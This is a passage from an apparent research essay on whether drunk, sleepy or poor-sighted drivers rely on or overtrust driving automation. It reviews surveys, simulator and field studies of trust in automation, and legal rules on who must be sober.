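To measure *q*, researchers need to stage failures and count how often people miss them. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a method they could use. In every automated drive, the simulated car headed towards a motorcycle without warning the driver, and would have hit it unless the driver stepped in. Researchers could repeat this with people who had drunk alcohol or a placebo, or who had gone without sleep.

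The experiment would have to be large. With 250 staged failures, researchers would expect five misses if *q* were 0.02 and ten if it were at the break-even point of 0.04, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, they would expect 20 and 40, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. The participants in the motorcycle study also knew the system might fail, and it failed on every drive, so they probably watched more closely than an owner would after months without trouble. A more realistic test would stage only one failure per person, after a long, uneventful drive, so 1,000 failures would require 1,000 people.

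Carmakers are better placed to estimate *f*. They could simulate what would have happened in recorded interventions if the driver had done nothing. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) recommends tracking interventions and near misses, separating minor crashes from major ones, and evaluating the driver and the system together. Researchers would need separate results for night and glare, since a yearly average could hide what happens in the conditions in which impaired people most want help.

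Counting the extra trips is harder. White says that Austin's drink-driving specialists haven't noticed more impaired driving among people with Level 2 cars, but officers meet only the drivers they stop. When a carmaker releases new software to some owners before others, researchers could compare how often each group drives late at night. Because someone driving late may be sober, they would also need roadside breath surveys that recorded whether each car had assistance and whether it was on. But if the experiments put *q* above the break-even point, researchers wouldn't need to count the extra trips, because assistance would already be making the existing ones more dangerous.

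## Do people choose automation when they are impaired?

About half of the drinkers in an Australian survey said they would probably use a driverless car after drinking, and one simulator experiment suggests that tired drivers are more likely to switch on automation. Much less evidence exists about what impaired people choose on real roads, but it suggests that they respond to cost, convenience and how tired they feel, which can differ greatly from their actual crash risk.

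### What people say they would do

In *Intention to use a fully automated car* (2014), Payre, Cestac and Delhomme surveyed 421 French drivers aged 19 to 73 about a car that could steer, control its speed and carry out manoeuvres by itself. Of these drivers, 68.1% accepted the idea. Interest in using the car when unfit to drive was one of the main predictors of whether someone intended to use it. Together, all the predictors accounted for 67% of the variation in intentions.

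That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers counted interest in impaired use as part of acceptability, and people who find a car acceptable tend to say they intend to use it. The 68.1% is also the share who accepted the car in general, so it doesn't measure how many would use it drunk. French enthusiasm may not carry over to other countries. When researchers asked 1,563 people in Australia, France and Sweden similar questions, the French had the strongest intentions to use highly automated cars.

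*The Potential Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Alcohol Consumption and Drink‐Driving Behaviours* (Booth, Norman and Pettigrew, 2020) reports a survey of 1,334 Australians who drank and were old enough to drive. Of these, 49% said they were likely to use an autonomous vehicle after drinking. Younger people, more frequent drinkers, people who liked the technology and those who preferred using shared vehicles to owning one were more likely to say so.

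Czech respondents seemed less keen. In *What are the factors determining user intentions to use AV while impaired?*, Thapa, Gabrhel and Mishra (2021) analysed a survey of 1,065 people from 2017 and 2018 that covered impairment from alcohol, medicine and fatigue. Respondents viewed autonomous vehicles positively overall but were reluctant to use them while impaired, which the researchers attribute to distrust of the technology.

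The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Although 49% of the Australian drinkers said they were likely to use the car, the other 51% did not, and another researcher might have called that reluctance. The Czech survey also covered more kinds of impairment and wasn't restricted to drinkers.

Thapa and colleagues used a model that infers each attitude, such as how risky a person thinks the cars are, from her answers to several related statements. It then estimates how much attitudes and personal characteristics each affect the probability that she would hand over the driving. Attitudes mattered more, so the researchers suggest that policymakers could increase use by changing them. But people reported their attitudes and intentions in the same survey, and someone who already likes the idea of being driven home may play down the risks. In that case, persuading other people that the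 risks are small might not change what they do.

### Sober answers about drunk decisions

The respondents were presumably sober when they filled in these questionnaires. A woman who approves of driverless taxis when sober may still drive home drunk if her car is outside and the taxi is 15 minutes away. If alcohol narrows her attention, the wait may matter more to her than the risk of a crash.

People's sober intentions should predict the choices they make before they start drinking better than the ones they make afterwards. If they take a taxi to a party, they won't have a car there to drive home, but if they drive, they have to decide again at midnight, when leaving the car means fetching it the next day. A survey that asked people how they would travel to a party might therefore predict drink-driving better than one that asked how they would get home.

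The surveys also provide little evidence about Level 2 assistance. Booth and colleagues introduced autonomous vehicles as removing the need for a driver, and the French questionnaire described a car that could do all the driving. Someone could sensibly want such a car after four drinks but refuse to supervise a Tesla in the same state. These answers are therefore not evidence that drunk drivers will switch on the assistance in the cars they own now.

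People's willingness to be driven may also have changed since these surveys, now that driverless taxis operate on city streets. According to AAA's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*, 74% of American drivers in a 2025 survey had heard of robotaxis, but 53% said they wouldn't choose to ride in one. The question wasn't about impairment. When drunk, some people who prefer to drive when sober might accept a robotaxi rather than walk a long way, while others might worry more about being alone in a driverless car.

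Surveys about past behaviour avoid some of these problems because they ask what people did when they had a real choice. In *Driving and cannabis use*, a survey in California after the state legalised recreational cannabis, 53% of current users said they had used a designated driver after taking the drug, 42% a taxi and 26% public transport. These groups overlap, and each includes anyone who had used that option at least once, so someone who took one taxi and drove home on 20 other nights would count among the 42%.

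The same survey suggests that people may accept a risky ride because they don't see it as risky. Among current users, 38% had ridden with a driver who had recently used cannabis, and 89% of those passengers had felt safe. Some may have been right, since recent use doesn't prove that the driver was impaired. But passengers who feel safe have little reason to pay for a taxi, even if they are wrong.

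### Would people drink more?

In the Australian survey, 37% of respondents said they would be likely to drink more if they were going to use an autonomous vehicle afterwards. Booth and colleagues expect driverless cars to reduce drink-driving but make heavy drinking more common. The researchers measured only what people expected to do, although *Study finds driverless cars reduce drunk driving, but increase binge drinking* (Beasley, 2020) presents this as an observed effect of the cars. Pettigrew says in the same article that researchers will need to check whether people change their drinking as they predict.

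The survey measured how many people would drink more, not how much more they would drink. If 37% of drinkers each drank 10% more and everyone else drank the same amount as before, total consumption would rise by 3.7%, assuming both groups started from the same average. That is close to the 3.6% rise in drinks per drinking day that Teltser and Burgdorf found after Uber arrived in American cities. The 10% is made up, so the match doesn't confirm the survey, but it shows that total consumption can rise only slightly even when many people drink more. The rise would be larger if the people who drank more were already heavy drinkers, which is plausible because frequent drinkers were more likely to expect to drink more.

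Drinking more can be a rational response to a safer way home. If someone stops at two glasses only because she has to drive, a driverless taxi removes her reason to stop. The taxi doesn't protect her from the other risks of drinking more, such as harming her health or getting hurt in some other way.

### Tired drivers who can switch automation on

Neubauer, Matthews and colleagues tested whether tired drivers choose automation when they can. In *Fatigue and Voluntary Utilization of Automation in Simulated Driving* (2012), they assigned people to a monotonous 35-minute drive in a simulator, either without automation or with the option to switch on full automation. In the last five minutes, everyone had to drive manually and respond to an emergency.

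According to the published abstract, people who were already tired before the drive were more likely to choose automation. But having the option didn't relieve the fatigue and stress of the dull drive. Those who used the automation became more distressed, especially if they were prone to fatigue. The group with the option was also slower to start steering in the emergency.

This single experiment is weak support for the claim that tired drivers turn to automation, because two descriptions of it seem to conflict. *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, a later set of slides by Matthews, reports that people who felt more engaged before the drive used automation more. Engagement normally falls as people get tired, and the slides show it dropping during automated driving, so the slides and the abstract seem to disagree about who chose automation. Both could be true if, for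 example, some people arrived tired but keen to take part. The abstract summarises a peer-reviewed article, which is a reason to prefer it, but Matthews worked on the experiment and is unlikely to have misunderstood it.

Participants could switch automation on for five minutes at a time, and in the slides Matthews compares 44 who did with 49 who didn't. If everyone in this comparison had the option, just under half took it. Many people preferred to keep driving, even though the drive was designed to be boring. They may have enjoyed it more than the researchers intended, or trusted their own driving more than the machine's.

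The evidence that automation caused distress is weaker than the evidence that it slowed steering. The researchers decided who had the option of using automation, but the participants decided whether to use it. People who found the drive unpleasant may have switched it on for that reason and would have become distressed anyway. The steering result compares everyone who had the option with everyone who didn't, which avoids this problem if the researchers assigned people at random. This comparison may understate the delay among those who used the system. If only they were slower, and they made up about half of the group with the option, their average delay would be about twice the group's. But Neubauer and colleagues suggest that just having the option may be distracting, so the others could have been slower too.

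The automation in this experiment did all the driving while it was on, so the result applies best to a Level 3 car that hands control back before the end of the trip.

Tired people don't always rely more on automation. Matthews also describes a simulation in which people supervised several drones for two hours, a task dull enough to tire them. The software's recommendations helped with a difficult surveillance task, but the operators followed them less often as time went on. He suggests they may have been dropping part of the work. Switching on a car's automation saves effort immediately, whereas considering a recommendation takes some effort. A tired person might therefore use the first kind of automation more and the second less, even if her trust in both stays the same.

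### Do sleepy drivers use assistance on real roads?

Researchers can use cameras in ordinary cars to study whether people choose automation when they are impaired. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) describes a study in which 120 people near Washington, DC, each borrowed a car with adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance for four weeks. Drivers showed signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of the sampled periods with both systems on and 3.4% of those with neither on.

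That difference could arise because sleepy drivers switch assistance on or because assistance makes them sleepy. A long, straight motorway could also encourage people to use assistance and separately make them drowsy. If the researchers had sampled 500 periods with assistance on and 500 with it off, they would have found 27 drowsy periods with it on and 17 with it off. Assistance would then have been on in 61% of the drowsy periods and about 49% of the others. Those figures could mean that drowsy drivers prefer assistance, but the same figures would appear if drivers switched it on while alert and then began to nod off.

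The Foundation also analysed data from 30 people who drove their own cars for about a year. Drowsiness was much rarer among them, at 0.6%. People may drive differently in a borrowed car with unfamiliar technology, so the result for the borrowed cars may not hold for owners.

To separate the explanations, researchers need to know whether the driver got sleepy before or after switching the system on. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) announced a Foundation project designed to examine, among other things, whether drivers start Level 2 assistance when they are becoming drowsy. The project uses recordings of more than 230 drivers, each followed for up to 18 months. Some drivers might instead switch the system off to keep themselves awake. The questionnaire in *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence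 how drivers use partial automation?* included sleepiness as a possible reason for switching off.

If impaired drivers relied heavily on driver assistance, its use might be more common late at night. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024), which used data from 47 vehicles, found no sizeable difference between the times of day when people used Level 2 features and when they drove in general. Most use was on motorways, and on trips when people used the features, they had them on for about 32% of the time.

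This is some evidence against a large rise in use after dark, including by people who have trouble seeing at night. But it is weak evidence about drunk or sleepy drivers, because they make up only part of the traffic at any hour. Suppose 5% of trips happen late at night, one in ten of those drivers is impaired, and impaired drivers are twice as likely as others to switch the system on. Late-night trips would then account for about 5.5% of all use instead of 5%. A study of 47 vehicles could not detect such a small difference, even though the impaired drivers' behaviour had changed a lot.

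In another study, drivers used Level 2 assistance more than 70% of the time for six to eight weeks (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023). Strayer, Tsogtbaatar and colleagues explain in the published article that they had advised drivers to use it on interstates whenever they thought it was safe, so the figure partly measures how well people followed advice, not just what they preferred. Drivers used assistance less when driving was more demanding. This makes sense if they doubted that the system could cope, but it also means they did more of the hardest driving themselves.

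Some drivers sleep with assistance on. Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's systems and found that drivers became complacent as they got used to Autopilot. The misuse they recorded included sleeping at the wheel and hanging weights on it to imitate a driver's hands. Fitting a weight takes planning, so at least some of this misuse was deliberate. But the interviews can't show how common it is, or whether people used Autopilot because they were tired.

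### What ride-hailing can and can't show

Drinkers can already take an Uber or a similar service instead of driving. Passengers can fall asleep, as they could in a driverless taxi, so the effects of these services are better evidence about Level 4 automation than about driver assistance that a drunk person has to supervise.

Studies of other ways to get home have given mixed results. Researchers linked Uber to fewer road deaths in California, but Jackson and Owens found that late-night trains reduced drink-driving arrests mainly where bars were close to a station. People may take a train only if it is a short walk away, and a citywide average would partly hide this pattern.

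Results can also vary because a new service replaces different kinds of trips in different places. Suppose 100 people take a ride home after drinking. Without the service, 20 would have driven drunk, 50 would have gone with another sober driver, and 30 would have stayed at home. In the earlier example, a ten-mile trip had an expected harm of $8 with a drunk driver and $2 with a sober one. The service therefore prevents $120 of harm by replacing drunk driving and adds $60 through the new trips, a net benefit of $60. If only ten people would have driven drunk and 60 would have found another sober driver, the service prevents $60 of harm and adds $60. A researcher could then find no effect on crashes even though ten people got home more safely.

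A driverless taxi may be safer than a sober human driver, so ride-hailing studies could understate its benefit. If its expected harm is $1 a trip, as in the earlier example, it would prevent $100 of harm in the second case, ignoring the miles it drives empty.

People may not use a driverless taxi as they use an Uber. Some may feel safer without a stranger at the wheel, while others may want a driver there if they are too drunk to get to their door unaided. Deng (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi*, studied people who had used real services and found that they first tried them mainly because of low fares, recommendations from people they knew and curiosity. None of these reasons depends on being unfit to drive. Low fares could still reduce drink-driving, because people who don't realise they are unfit to drive may take a robotaxi to save money.

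Waymo has estimated how much removing impaired drivers would reduce fatal crashes, in an analysis supported by the campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving. According to MATR's *Waymo Study Shows Removing Drunk Drivers Cuts Fatal Crashes Significantly* (2026), Waymo's researchers modelled driving in the 50 most populous American urban areas using 2023 crash data. Removing impaired drivers in the model lowered the rate of fatal crashes by 23% on average, with reductions ranging from 13% in Minneapolis to 31% in Houston.

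The model removes impaired drivers from the road without accounting for whether they would agree to stop driving. If half of all impaired driving moved to taxis about as safe as sober drivers, the average reduction would be about 11.5%, assuming the people who switched were as dangerous as those who didn't. The reduction would be smaller if the most dangerous drinkers kept driving. The Australian survey can't rule this out because it measured how often people drank, which is a poor guide to how badly they drive.

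### Risk, feeling, punishment or effort?

People who say they would take a driverless car after drinking are making a sensible choice if the car has a safety record like Waymo's, but they may not be choosing it because of the crash risk. They might want to avoid losing their licence or to sleep on the way home.

To find out whether people avoid driving because they fear crashing or because they fear punishment, researchers could compare drunk people with tired people whose crash risk is similar. Sleeping only four to five hours raises crash risk about as much as a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. Someone who knew this and cared only about crashing would want a taxi about equally in both cases, while someone who cared mainly about arrest would want one much more after drinking, because the police can't test for tiredness. But people might also choose the taxi far more often after drinking because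 they don't know how dangerous tiredness is, so researchers would also need to ask them to estimate their risk.

There is more evidence that tired people act on how they feel. Drivers in the Iowa simulator were more likely to take a break when they felt sleepier. Neubauer and colleagues also measured fatigue by asking drivers about it, so if their abstract is right, the drivers who chose automation were those who felt tired. Acting on that feeling would often lead people to hand over the driving when they should after one late night, but after two weeks of short nights they may feel almost normal and keep driving, however good the automation is.

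The wish to save effort also fits the heavy use of assistance on motorways, where it is easy to switch on and leave on, and the drone operators' growing neglect of advice that they had to think about. It would also explain why a tired driver might choose Level 2 assistance, which immediately relieves her of steering, rather than lose time at a rest area. However, drivers also use assistance on motorways because carmakers design it for motorways, so motorway use alone doesn't show that they want to save effort.

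For the woman at the party, the driverless taxi is both the safest and the easiest way home if it comes quickly and doesn't cost much. If it is expensive or half an hour away, switching on her car's driver assistance becomes the easy choice, and her decision depends on whether she recognises that she is too drunk to supervise it.

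## Does impairment lead people to trust automation too much?

The best evidence suggests that sleep loss makes people less likely to trust automation too much. People who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked a computer's advice more carefully than they did when rested, and fewer people followed it when it was wrong. In other experiments, tired people came to rely less on a machine, or relied more on advice from other humans. None of this research involved driving, and there seem to be no experiments on whether alcohol changes how much people trust automation.

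### Trust in the machine, confidence in yourself

Lee and Moray found in 1994 that people tend to use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, had studied the link using a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's leaning for or against automation together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers, with part of that due to the leanings.

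Suppose the woman at the party scores drivers out of ten. When sober, she gives herself 8 and her car's Level 2 assistance 6, so she drives by hand. After four drinks, her true score is 4. If she still believes it is 8, she will turn down a driverless taxi that she rates at 7 and drive home. If she notices the change and marks herself down to 4, she will accept the taxi, which is the right choice. But if there is no taxi, she will switch on the assistance by the same comparison, because 6 is more than 4.

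The driver based her rating of 6 for the assistance on using it sober, when she could correct it. It may deserve a much lower rating when she is drunk. An impaired person who still feels able to drive hands over too little, while one who feels unable to drive may hand over to a system that depends on her supervision. Recognizing her impairment prevents the first mistake but can lead to the second, unless she also understands that her rating assumed a sober supervisor.

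Her trust in the assistance stayed at 6 throughout, and she used it more only because her confidence in herself fell. A researcher who counted how often drunk people switch assistance on would therefore see reliance rise even though trust had not.

Whether impaired people more often hand over too much of the driving or too little depends on whether their confidence falls as far as their ability. In Garrisson and colleagues' vodka experiment, drivers' ratings of their own driving barely fell at a blood alcohol level of 0.07%, which suggests that moderately drunk people are more likely to hand over too little.

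### What a test of overtrust needs

Liu and Hiraoka (2018), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, point out that neither the driver nor the car can detect overtrust as it happens, because the driver doesn't fully know the car's limits and the car can't measure the driver's beliefs. Only a third party who knows about both the limits and the beliefs can detect it.

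An experimenter can be that third party if she knows how reliable the system is, can make it fail at a chosen moment, and records how people check or correct it. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, so checking is a reasonable sign of doubt. The experimenter also has to test the same people impaired and unimpaired, because people differ a lot in how much they trust machines, and test half of them impaired first, because everyone learns with practice.

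Even a good record of behaviour can be hard to interpret. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of risk and automation failures, notes that people who trust a Level 3 car will probably monitor the driving less. Level 3 allows this, so looking away is evidence of misuse only at Level 2. Liu and colleagues tried using the position of the driver's right foot to measure trust. In their cruise-control experiment, most drivers tended to move the foot away from the pedals when they trusted the system completely. But foot position would have been misleading for the two cautious drivers, who kept a foot on the pedals when they trusted the system and sometimes moved it away when they didn't.

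### Sober drivers overtrust too

If sober people already trust their cars too much, overtrust in a drunk driver doesn't show that alcohol caused it. Suppose 40% of sober drivers and 50% of drunk drivers look away from the road in conditions their car's automation can't handle. Alcohol would then account for only 10 of the 50 percentage points, but someone who read only reports about drunk drivers might attribute all 50 to it.

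Overtrust is unlikely to be rare among sober drivers. IIHS surveyed regular users of Level 2 systems and found that many were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. It also found that people thought it safer to take their hands off the wheel with a system called "Autopilot" than with systems with more modest names. These surveys measure what people say they believe, and owners who say their car drives itself may still watch the road. But a misleading name could affect drivers even when they are sober.

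Liu and Hiraoka discuss a fatal 2016 crash in the United States, in which a Level 2 car's camera failed to detect a white trailer crossing the road in strong sunlight. The driver had held the wheel for only 25 seconds in the previous 37 minutes of driving. Liu and Hiraoka infer that he overtrusted the system, which is plausible, but we can't be sure what he believed from how long he held the wheel.

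They also separate four kinds of overtrust, according to what the driver has misunderstood:

| What the driver misunderstands | Example |
|---|---|
| The rules the system was built for | Expecting a foreign system to recognise local road signs |
| Its purpose | Expecting adaptive cruise control to make an emergency stop |
| How it works | Using lane-keeping where the painted lines have worn away |
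| How well it performs | Expecting a camera to detect obstacles through glare |

Alcohol probably won't make drivers forget what cruise control does, and those who never knew are just as mistaken when sober. But several of these mistakes become dangerous only when the driver fails to notice a change, such as worn lane markings or low sun, and an impaired driver may well be slower to notice it. She could have the same general opinion of the car as on any other day, but her trust at that moment would match the car's abilities less closely.

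Researchers can detect some overtrust from how people brake. According to Liu and colleagues, Itoh followed drivers through a series of events with adaptive cruise control and looked for overtrust in their speed when they braked, the gap to the car ahead and the time left before a collision. Repeating those measurements with tired or drunk drivers would show whether they wait longer for the car to act. Late braking alone wouldn't prove that they trusted the system more, since alcohol and sleepiness slow reactions anyway, so researchers would also need to measure how late the same people brake without it.

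### Checking a computer's advice after a night awake

One experiment comes close to the ideal test, although it did not involve driving. Thirty-two engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When something broke, an alarm came on and a computer aid gave a diagnosis. The students could verify the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs. Each stayed visible for only ten seconds after a click, so the researchers knew what each student had checked.

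Every student did the task once by day and once between 4 and 8 am, after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. The researchers warned them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check it. The aid gave the right diagnosis every time until near the end of the second session, when it gave a wrong one.

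| | By day | At night, after more than 20 hours awake |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Relevant readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| People who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The extra time is weak evidence of care, because tired people do most things more slowly. But the participants were only about 5% slower at night on a simple reaction test, and they took 16% longer over the diagnosis. Slowness also can't explain why they checked more of the readings.

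The last row compares different people, since each student could encounter the first wrong diagnosis only once. The groups were small, but a gap as wide as 7 to 1 would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The gap also fits with how much the students had checked. The seven who followed the wrong diagnosis by day had looked at an average of 62% of the readings needed to verify it, while the nine who rejected it had looked at all of them.

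Sleep loss seems to have made these students more careful. The researchers suggest that the students knew they were likely to make mistakes and tried to compensate, or that clicking through the gauges helped them stay awake. Both explanations depend on people realising how tired they are. On average, the students rated their sleepiness at 4.7 out of 7 at night, compared with 2.4 by day. Someone who has slept six hours a night for a fortnight may be just as impaired without feeling nearly as sleepy, and would have less reason to take extra care.

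The students' care also had drawbacks, as they found the work took more effort at night and responded more slowly to a secondary task. Some of them had a more automated aid that could repair the fault as well as diagnose it. With it, they performed as well at night as by day, but when the researchers took it away, they struggled more at night than by day.

A Level 2 driver would find it much harder to be careful in this way. An alarm prompted the students to check, and they had a list of readings to look at and a few seconds to do it. The driver has to watch for a mistake that may come at any moment or not at all. The experiment suggests that tired people don't trust a machine blindly when something prompts them to examine its advice, but it gives much less reason to think they will keep checking the machine for an hour on an empty motorway.

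### Relying on machines less as the hours pass

Boredom and long hours could affect trust differently from a missed night's sleep. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 students supervise four simulated drones for two hours. This appears to be the drone simulation that Matthews describes in his slides. In the harder of two main tasks, the students had to tell enemy tanks from very similar friendly ones, and an aid recommended whether to authorise a strike. The students had 20 seconds to accept or overrule each recommendation. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 86.7% of the time for the others.

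The researchers expected tired people to save effort by accepting the recommendation more often, but on the harder task, participants accepted it less often as time went on. On an easier task, counting symbols on a map, acceptance showed no clear trend.

The acceptance rate alone doesn't measure blind reliance, because people may accept good advice after checking it. Someone who checked perfectly would accept the 60% aid's advice 60% of the time and the better one's 86.7% of the time. By that standard, students accepted too much of the advice about the tanks at the start and too little by the end. If their trust changed in the same way, they went from overtrust to distrust in two hours.

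The students may have come to rely less on the aid because it was often wrong, rather than because they were tired. An hour with an aid that is wrong four times in ten gives anyone reason to start ignoring its advice, and reliance fell more steeply for the less reliable aid. Wohleber, Calhoun and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, add that people trusted the more reliable aid more, so they could tell the difference. Yet the students came to rely less even on the more reliable aid, although accepting its advice would have been an easy way to save effort. Wohleber offers the same explanation as Matthews, that tired students stopped judging the aid's advice. But how engaged or distressed each student felt didn't predict how much they relied on the aid, as it should have if fatigue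 drove the change.

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) faced a similar difficulty in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. They kept 36 military personnel awake for more than 24 hours and had them search sonar images of the sea floor for suspicious objects in four sessions. In three of these, software highlighted possible targets, with the same pattern of false alarms and misses each time. Accuracy held steady across those three sessions, but trust in the software fell.

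The software never got worse, so its performance can't explain the loss of trust. But people's experience of its false alarms also grew with each session, and there was no rested group to show the effect of that experience alone. There was also no session without the software late in the night, so it is hard to say how much it helped people maintain their accuracy.

In a smaller military study, *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) gave 22 drone operators a system for spotting targets that was either 90% or 70% accurate. The most fatigued operators trusted the more accurate system more than less fatigued operators did, and the less accurate system less. If that were a real effect, fatigue would make people's trust more sensitive to a system's accuracy, which would be welcome but surprising. However, the researchers did not induce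 fatigue, and dividing 22 people between two systems and three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four in each group on average.

Tired drivers may still switch a car's automation on more often, as Neubauer and colleagues reported, because that saves effort at once.

### Leaning on other people's advice

Sleep-deprived people do rely more on advice when they can't check it. Häusser, Leder and colleagues (2016), in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*, randomly assigned 96 students to a normal night or 24 hours without sleep. The students guessed the distance between pairs of European cities, saw another person's guess and then gave a final answer. The researchers measured how far they moved:

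weight of advice = |final guess − first guess| ÷ |advice − first guess|

Someone who first guesses 400 km, sees advice of 500 km and settles on 450 km has given the advice a weight of 50%. On average, the sleep-deprived students gave the advice they saw a weight of 43%, and the rested students 34%.

The students had two advisers and knew how each had supposedly ranked among 100 people who had done the task before. One had come 7th, with an average error of 16%, and the other 52nd, with an average error of 55%. Sleep loss had a larger effect on how the students treated the weaker adviser, which sounds like overtrust.

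But the rested students may have been too stubborn. The best weight for advice depends on how accurate each person is. If two people's errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out, the same rule as for combining feelings with facts gives:

best weight = (own error)² ÷ ((own error)² + (adviser's error)²)

The students' first guesses were wrong by about 46% when rested and 52% without sleep. With those figures, the best weights can be set beside the ones they used:

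| | Rested | Awake for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker adviser, weight used | 22% | 34% |
| Weaker adviser, best weight | 41% | 47% |
| Better adviser, weight used | 47% | 53% |
| Better adviser, best weight | 89% | 91% |

Both groups gave too little weight to both advisers, but the sleep-deprived students came closer to the best weight each time. With the better adviser, they caught up with the rested students, finishing with an average error of 23% against 24%. Sleep loss seems to have partly reduced the students' distrust of advice rather than made them trust it too much.

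The best weights are only rough. They imply that the sleep-deprived students should have gained more from the weaker adviser than the rested students did, but the sleep-deprived students reduced their error by about 5 percentage points and the rested students by about 8. That difference could be due to chance, or the sleep-deprived students may have followed the advice on the wrong questions.

The advice in the experiment came from people, and participants couldn't check a distance before answering. The life-support students were able to check the advice they received, and they did so. Perhaps tired people check advice when they can and rely on it otherwise. If so, a tired driver on a dark road might watch the steering closely, because she can see the lane markings, but assume that the cameras have detected pedestrians she can't see. This is a guess from two laboratory tasks, but a simulator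 study could test it by recording where tired drivers look.

### Knowing which jobs to hand over

Even people who judge the machine perfectly can make bad decisions about when to hand over the driving if they misjudge their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overestimated their own ability relied too little on help from an AI system. Fügener and colleagues (2022) found that people were poor at choosing which images to pass to an AI system for classification because they didn't know which ones they would get wrong themselves.

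A made-up example shows why that matters so much. A woman has to label 100 pictures. She would get 70 right, and the machine gets 80% right whatever the picture, so handing over everything would give 80. With perfect resolution, she hands over exactly the 30 she would get wrong, the machine gets 24 of them right, and the total rises to 94. With no resolution, she picks 30 at random. The machine again gets 24 right, but she gets only 49 of the remaining 70, and the total is 73, which is worse than handing over everything.

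There is some evidence that sleep loss makes it harder for people to tell when they are wrong. In the sonar experiment, Smith and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each decision. The longer people stayed awake, the less well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The evidence on average confidence is mixed. Häusser and colleagues cite two studies in which confidence fell along with performance as people got tired, while Smith and colleagues cite others suggesting that it can rise.

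The delegation experiments apply best to driverless taxis, where people also hand over the whole job, and less well to Level 2 systems, where the driver hands over only part of it. The participants were also presumably sober and awake. Someone who is bad at logic puzzles has probably been bad at them for years, but a woman deciding whether to drive home from a party has to notice that her driving has got worse since dinner.

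### Alcohol and poor night vision

The takeover experiment by Wiedemann and colleagues doesn't show whether drinkers trusted the automated car more than sober participants did, or checked on it less.

Drunk people may not behave like tired ones. The students in the life-support experiment took more care because they felt impaired and could still make the effort. Drinkers may not feel impaired enough to try, and even a small dose of alcohol makes it harder to watch two things at once. The paper on that experiment also cites studies in which sleep loss made people less willing to take risks, an effect few people would expect from alcohol.

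Alcohol might also stop people from adjusting their trust when the car makes mistakes. Lee found that a fault affected operators' trust over several trials. But an operator has to notice the fault first, and if drinkers are bad at detecting their own errors, they may also be bad at detecting the car's. A drunk driver could start the trip with a reasonable level of trust in her car and keep it after a series of near misses that would have alarmed her when sober. Alcohol myopia leads to a similar prediction, because smooth steering is easier to notice than a small chance of failure.

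The question is just as open for poor night vision. An older driver who knows that she sees badly in the dark has good reason to trust a car with better sensors, except perhaps in glare. Researchers could study how poor vision affects trust by having drivers use Level 2 assistance in a simulator, first wearing lenses like the ones Wood and colleagues used to imitate cataracts, then with normal sight.

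A test with alcohol could copy the life-support experiment. Each person would drive twice with the assistance on, once after alcohol and once after a placebo, and say beforehand which hazards they expected the car to handle. Cameras would record how often they looked at the road. The car would fail without warning only in the second session, because anyone who had seen it fail would watch for another failure.

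The main obstacle is the number of people needed. Sixteen in each group were enough to detect a difference as large as 7 to 1, but if 40% of sober drivers and 55% of drunk ones missed the failure, researchers would need about 170 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need drives without the assistance to distinguish drinkers who left the problem to the car from those who were too slow to react.

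## What can help when drivers cannot judge their own fitness?

Whether a drunk person may legally use an automated car depends on their role in it, not on how fit they feel. Cars could also check whether their drivers are fit, but the American government doesn't yet consider the sensors accurate enough to require. A breath-test lock on the ignition, a much older device, reduces reoffending among convicted drink-drivers while it is installed.

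### Who has to be sober?

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* puts the distinction between roles into law. A person is the "user-in-charge" if she is in a position to control an authorised car while it drives itself, which roughly matches the fallback role at Level 3. She commits no offence if the car jumps a red light, but she has no immunity for offences that concern her own condition, and she otherwise counts as the driver. A drunk user-in-charge could therefore be charged with drink-driving even if the car drove perfectly. These sections were not yet in force in August 2024.

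The car can require the user-in-charge to take over, and she loses her immunity when the time allowed for this runs out. She keeps the role, even if she climbs into the back seat, until someone else takes over or the feature is off.

If a car can complete the whole journey without anyone on board being able to drive, the Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the trip, and the person inside is a passenger. The Act also makes it an offence to use a vehicle without a driver or licensed oversight.

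German law treats a person who switches on a Level 3 system as the driver and requires them to stay alert enough to take over.

In Texas, supervising a Tesla while drunk counts as driving while intoxicated, but riding drunk in a Waymo is legal, according to the article quoted in *Autonomous vehicles and drunk driving*. Lieutenant White of the Austin police adds that a drunk person supervising a Tesla may still be caught even if the car steers smoothly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving has a "Mad Max" mode that can exceed the speed limit, and an officer who stops the car for speeding can arrest the person behind the wheel for being drunk.

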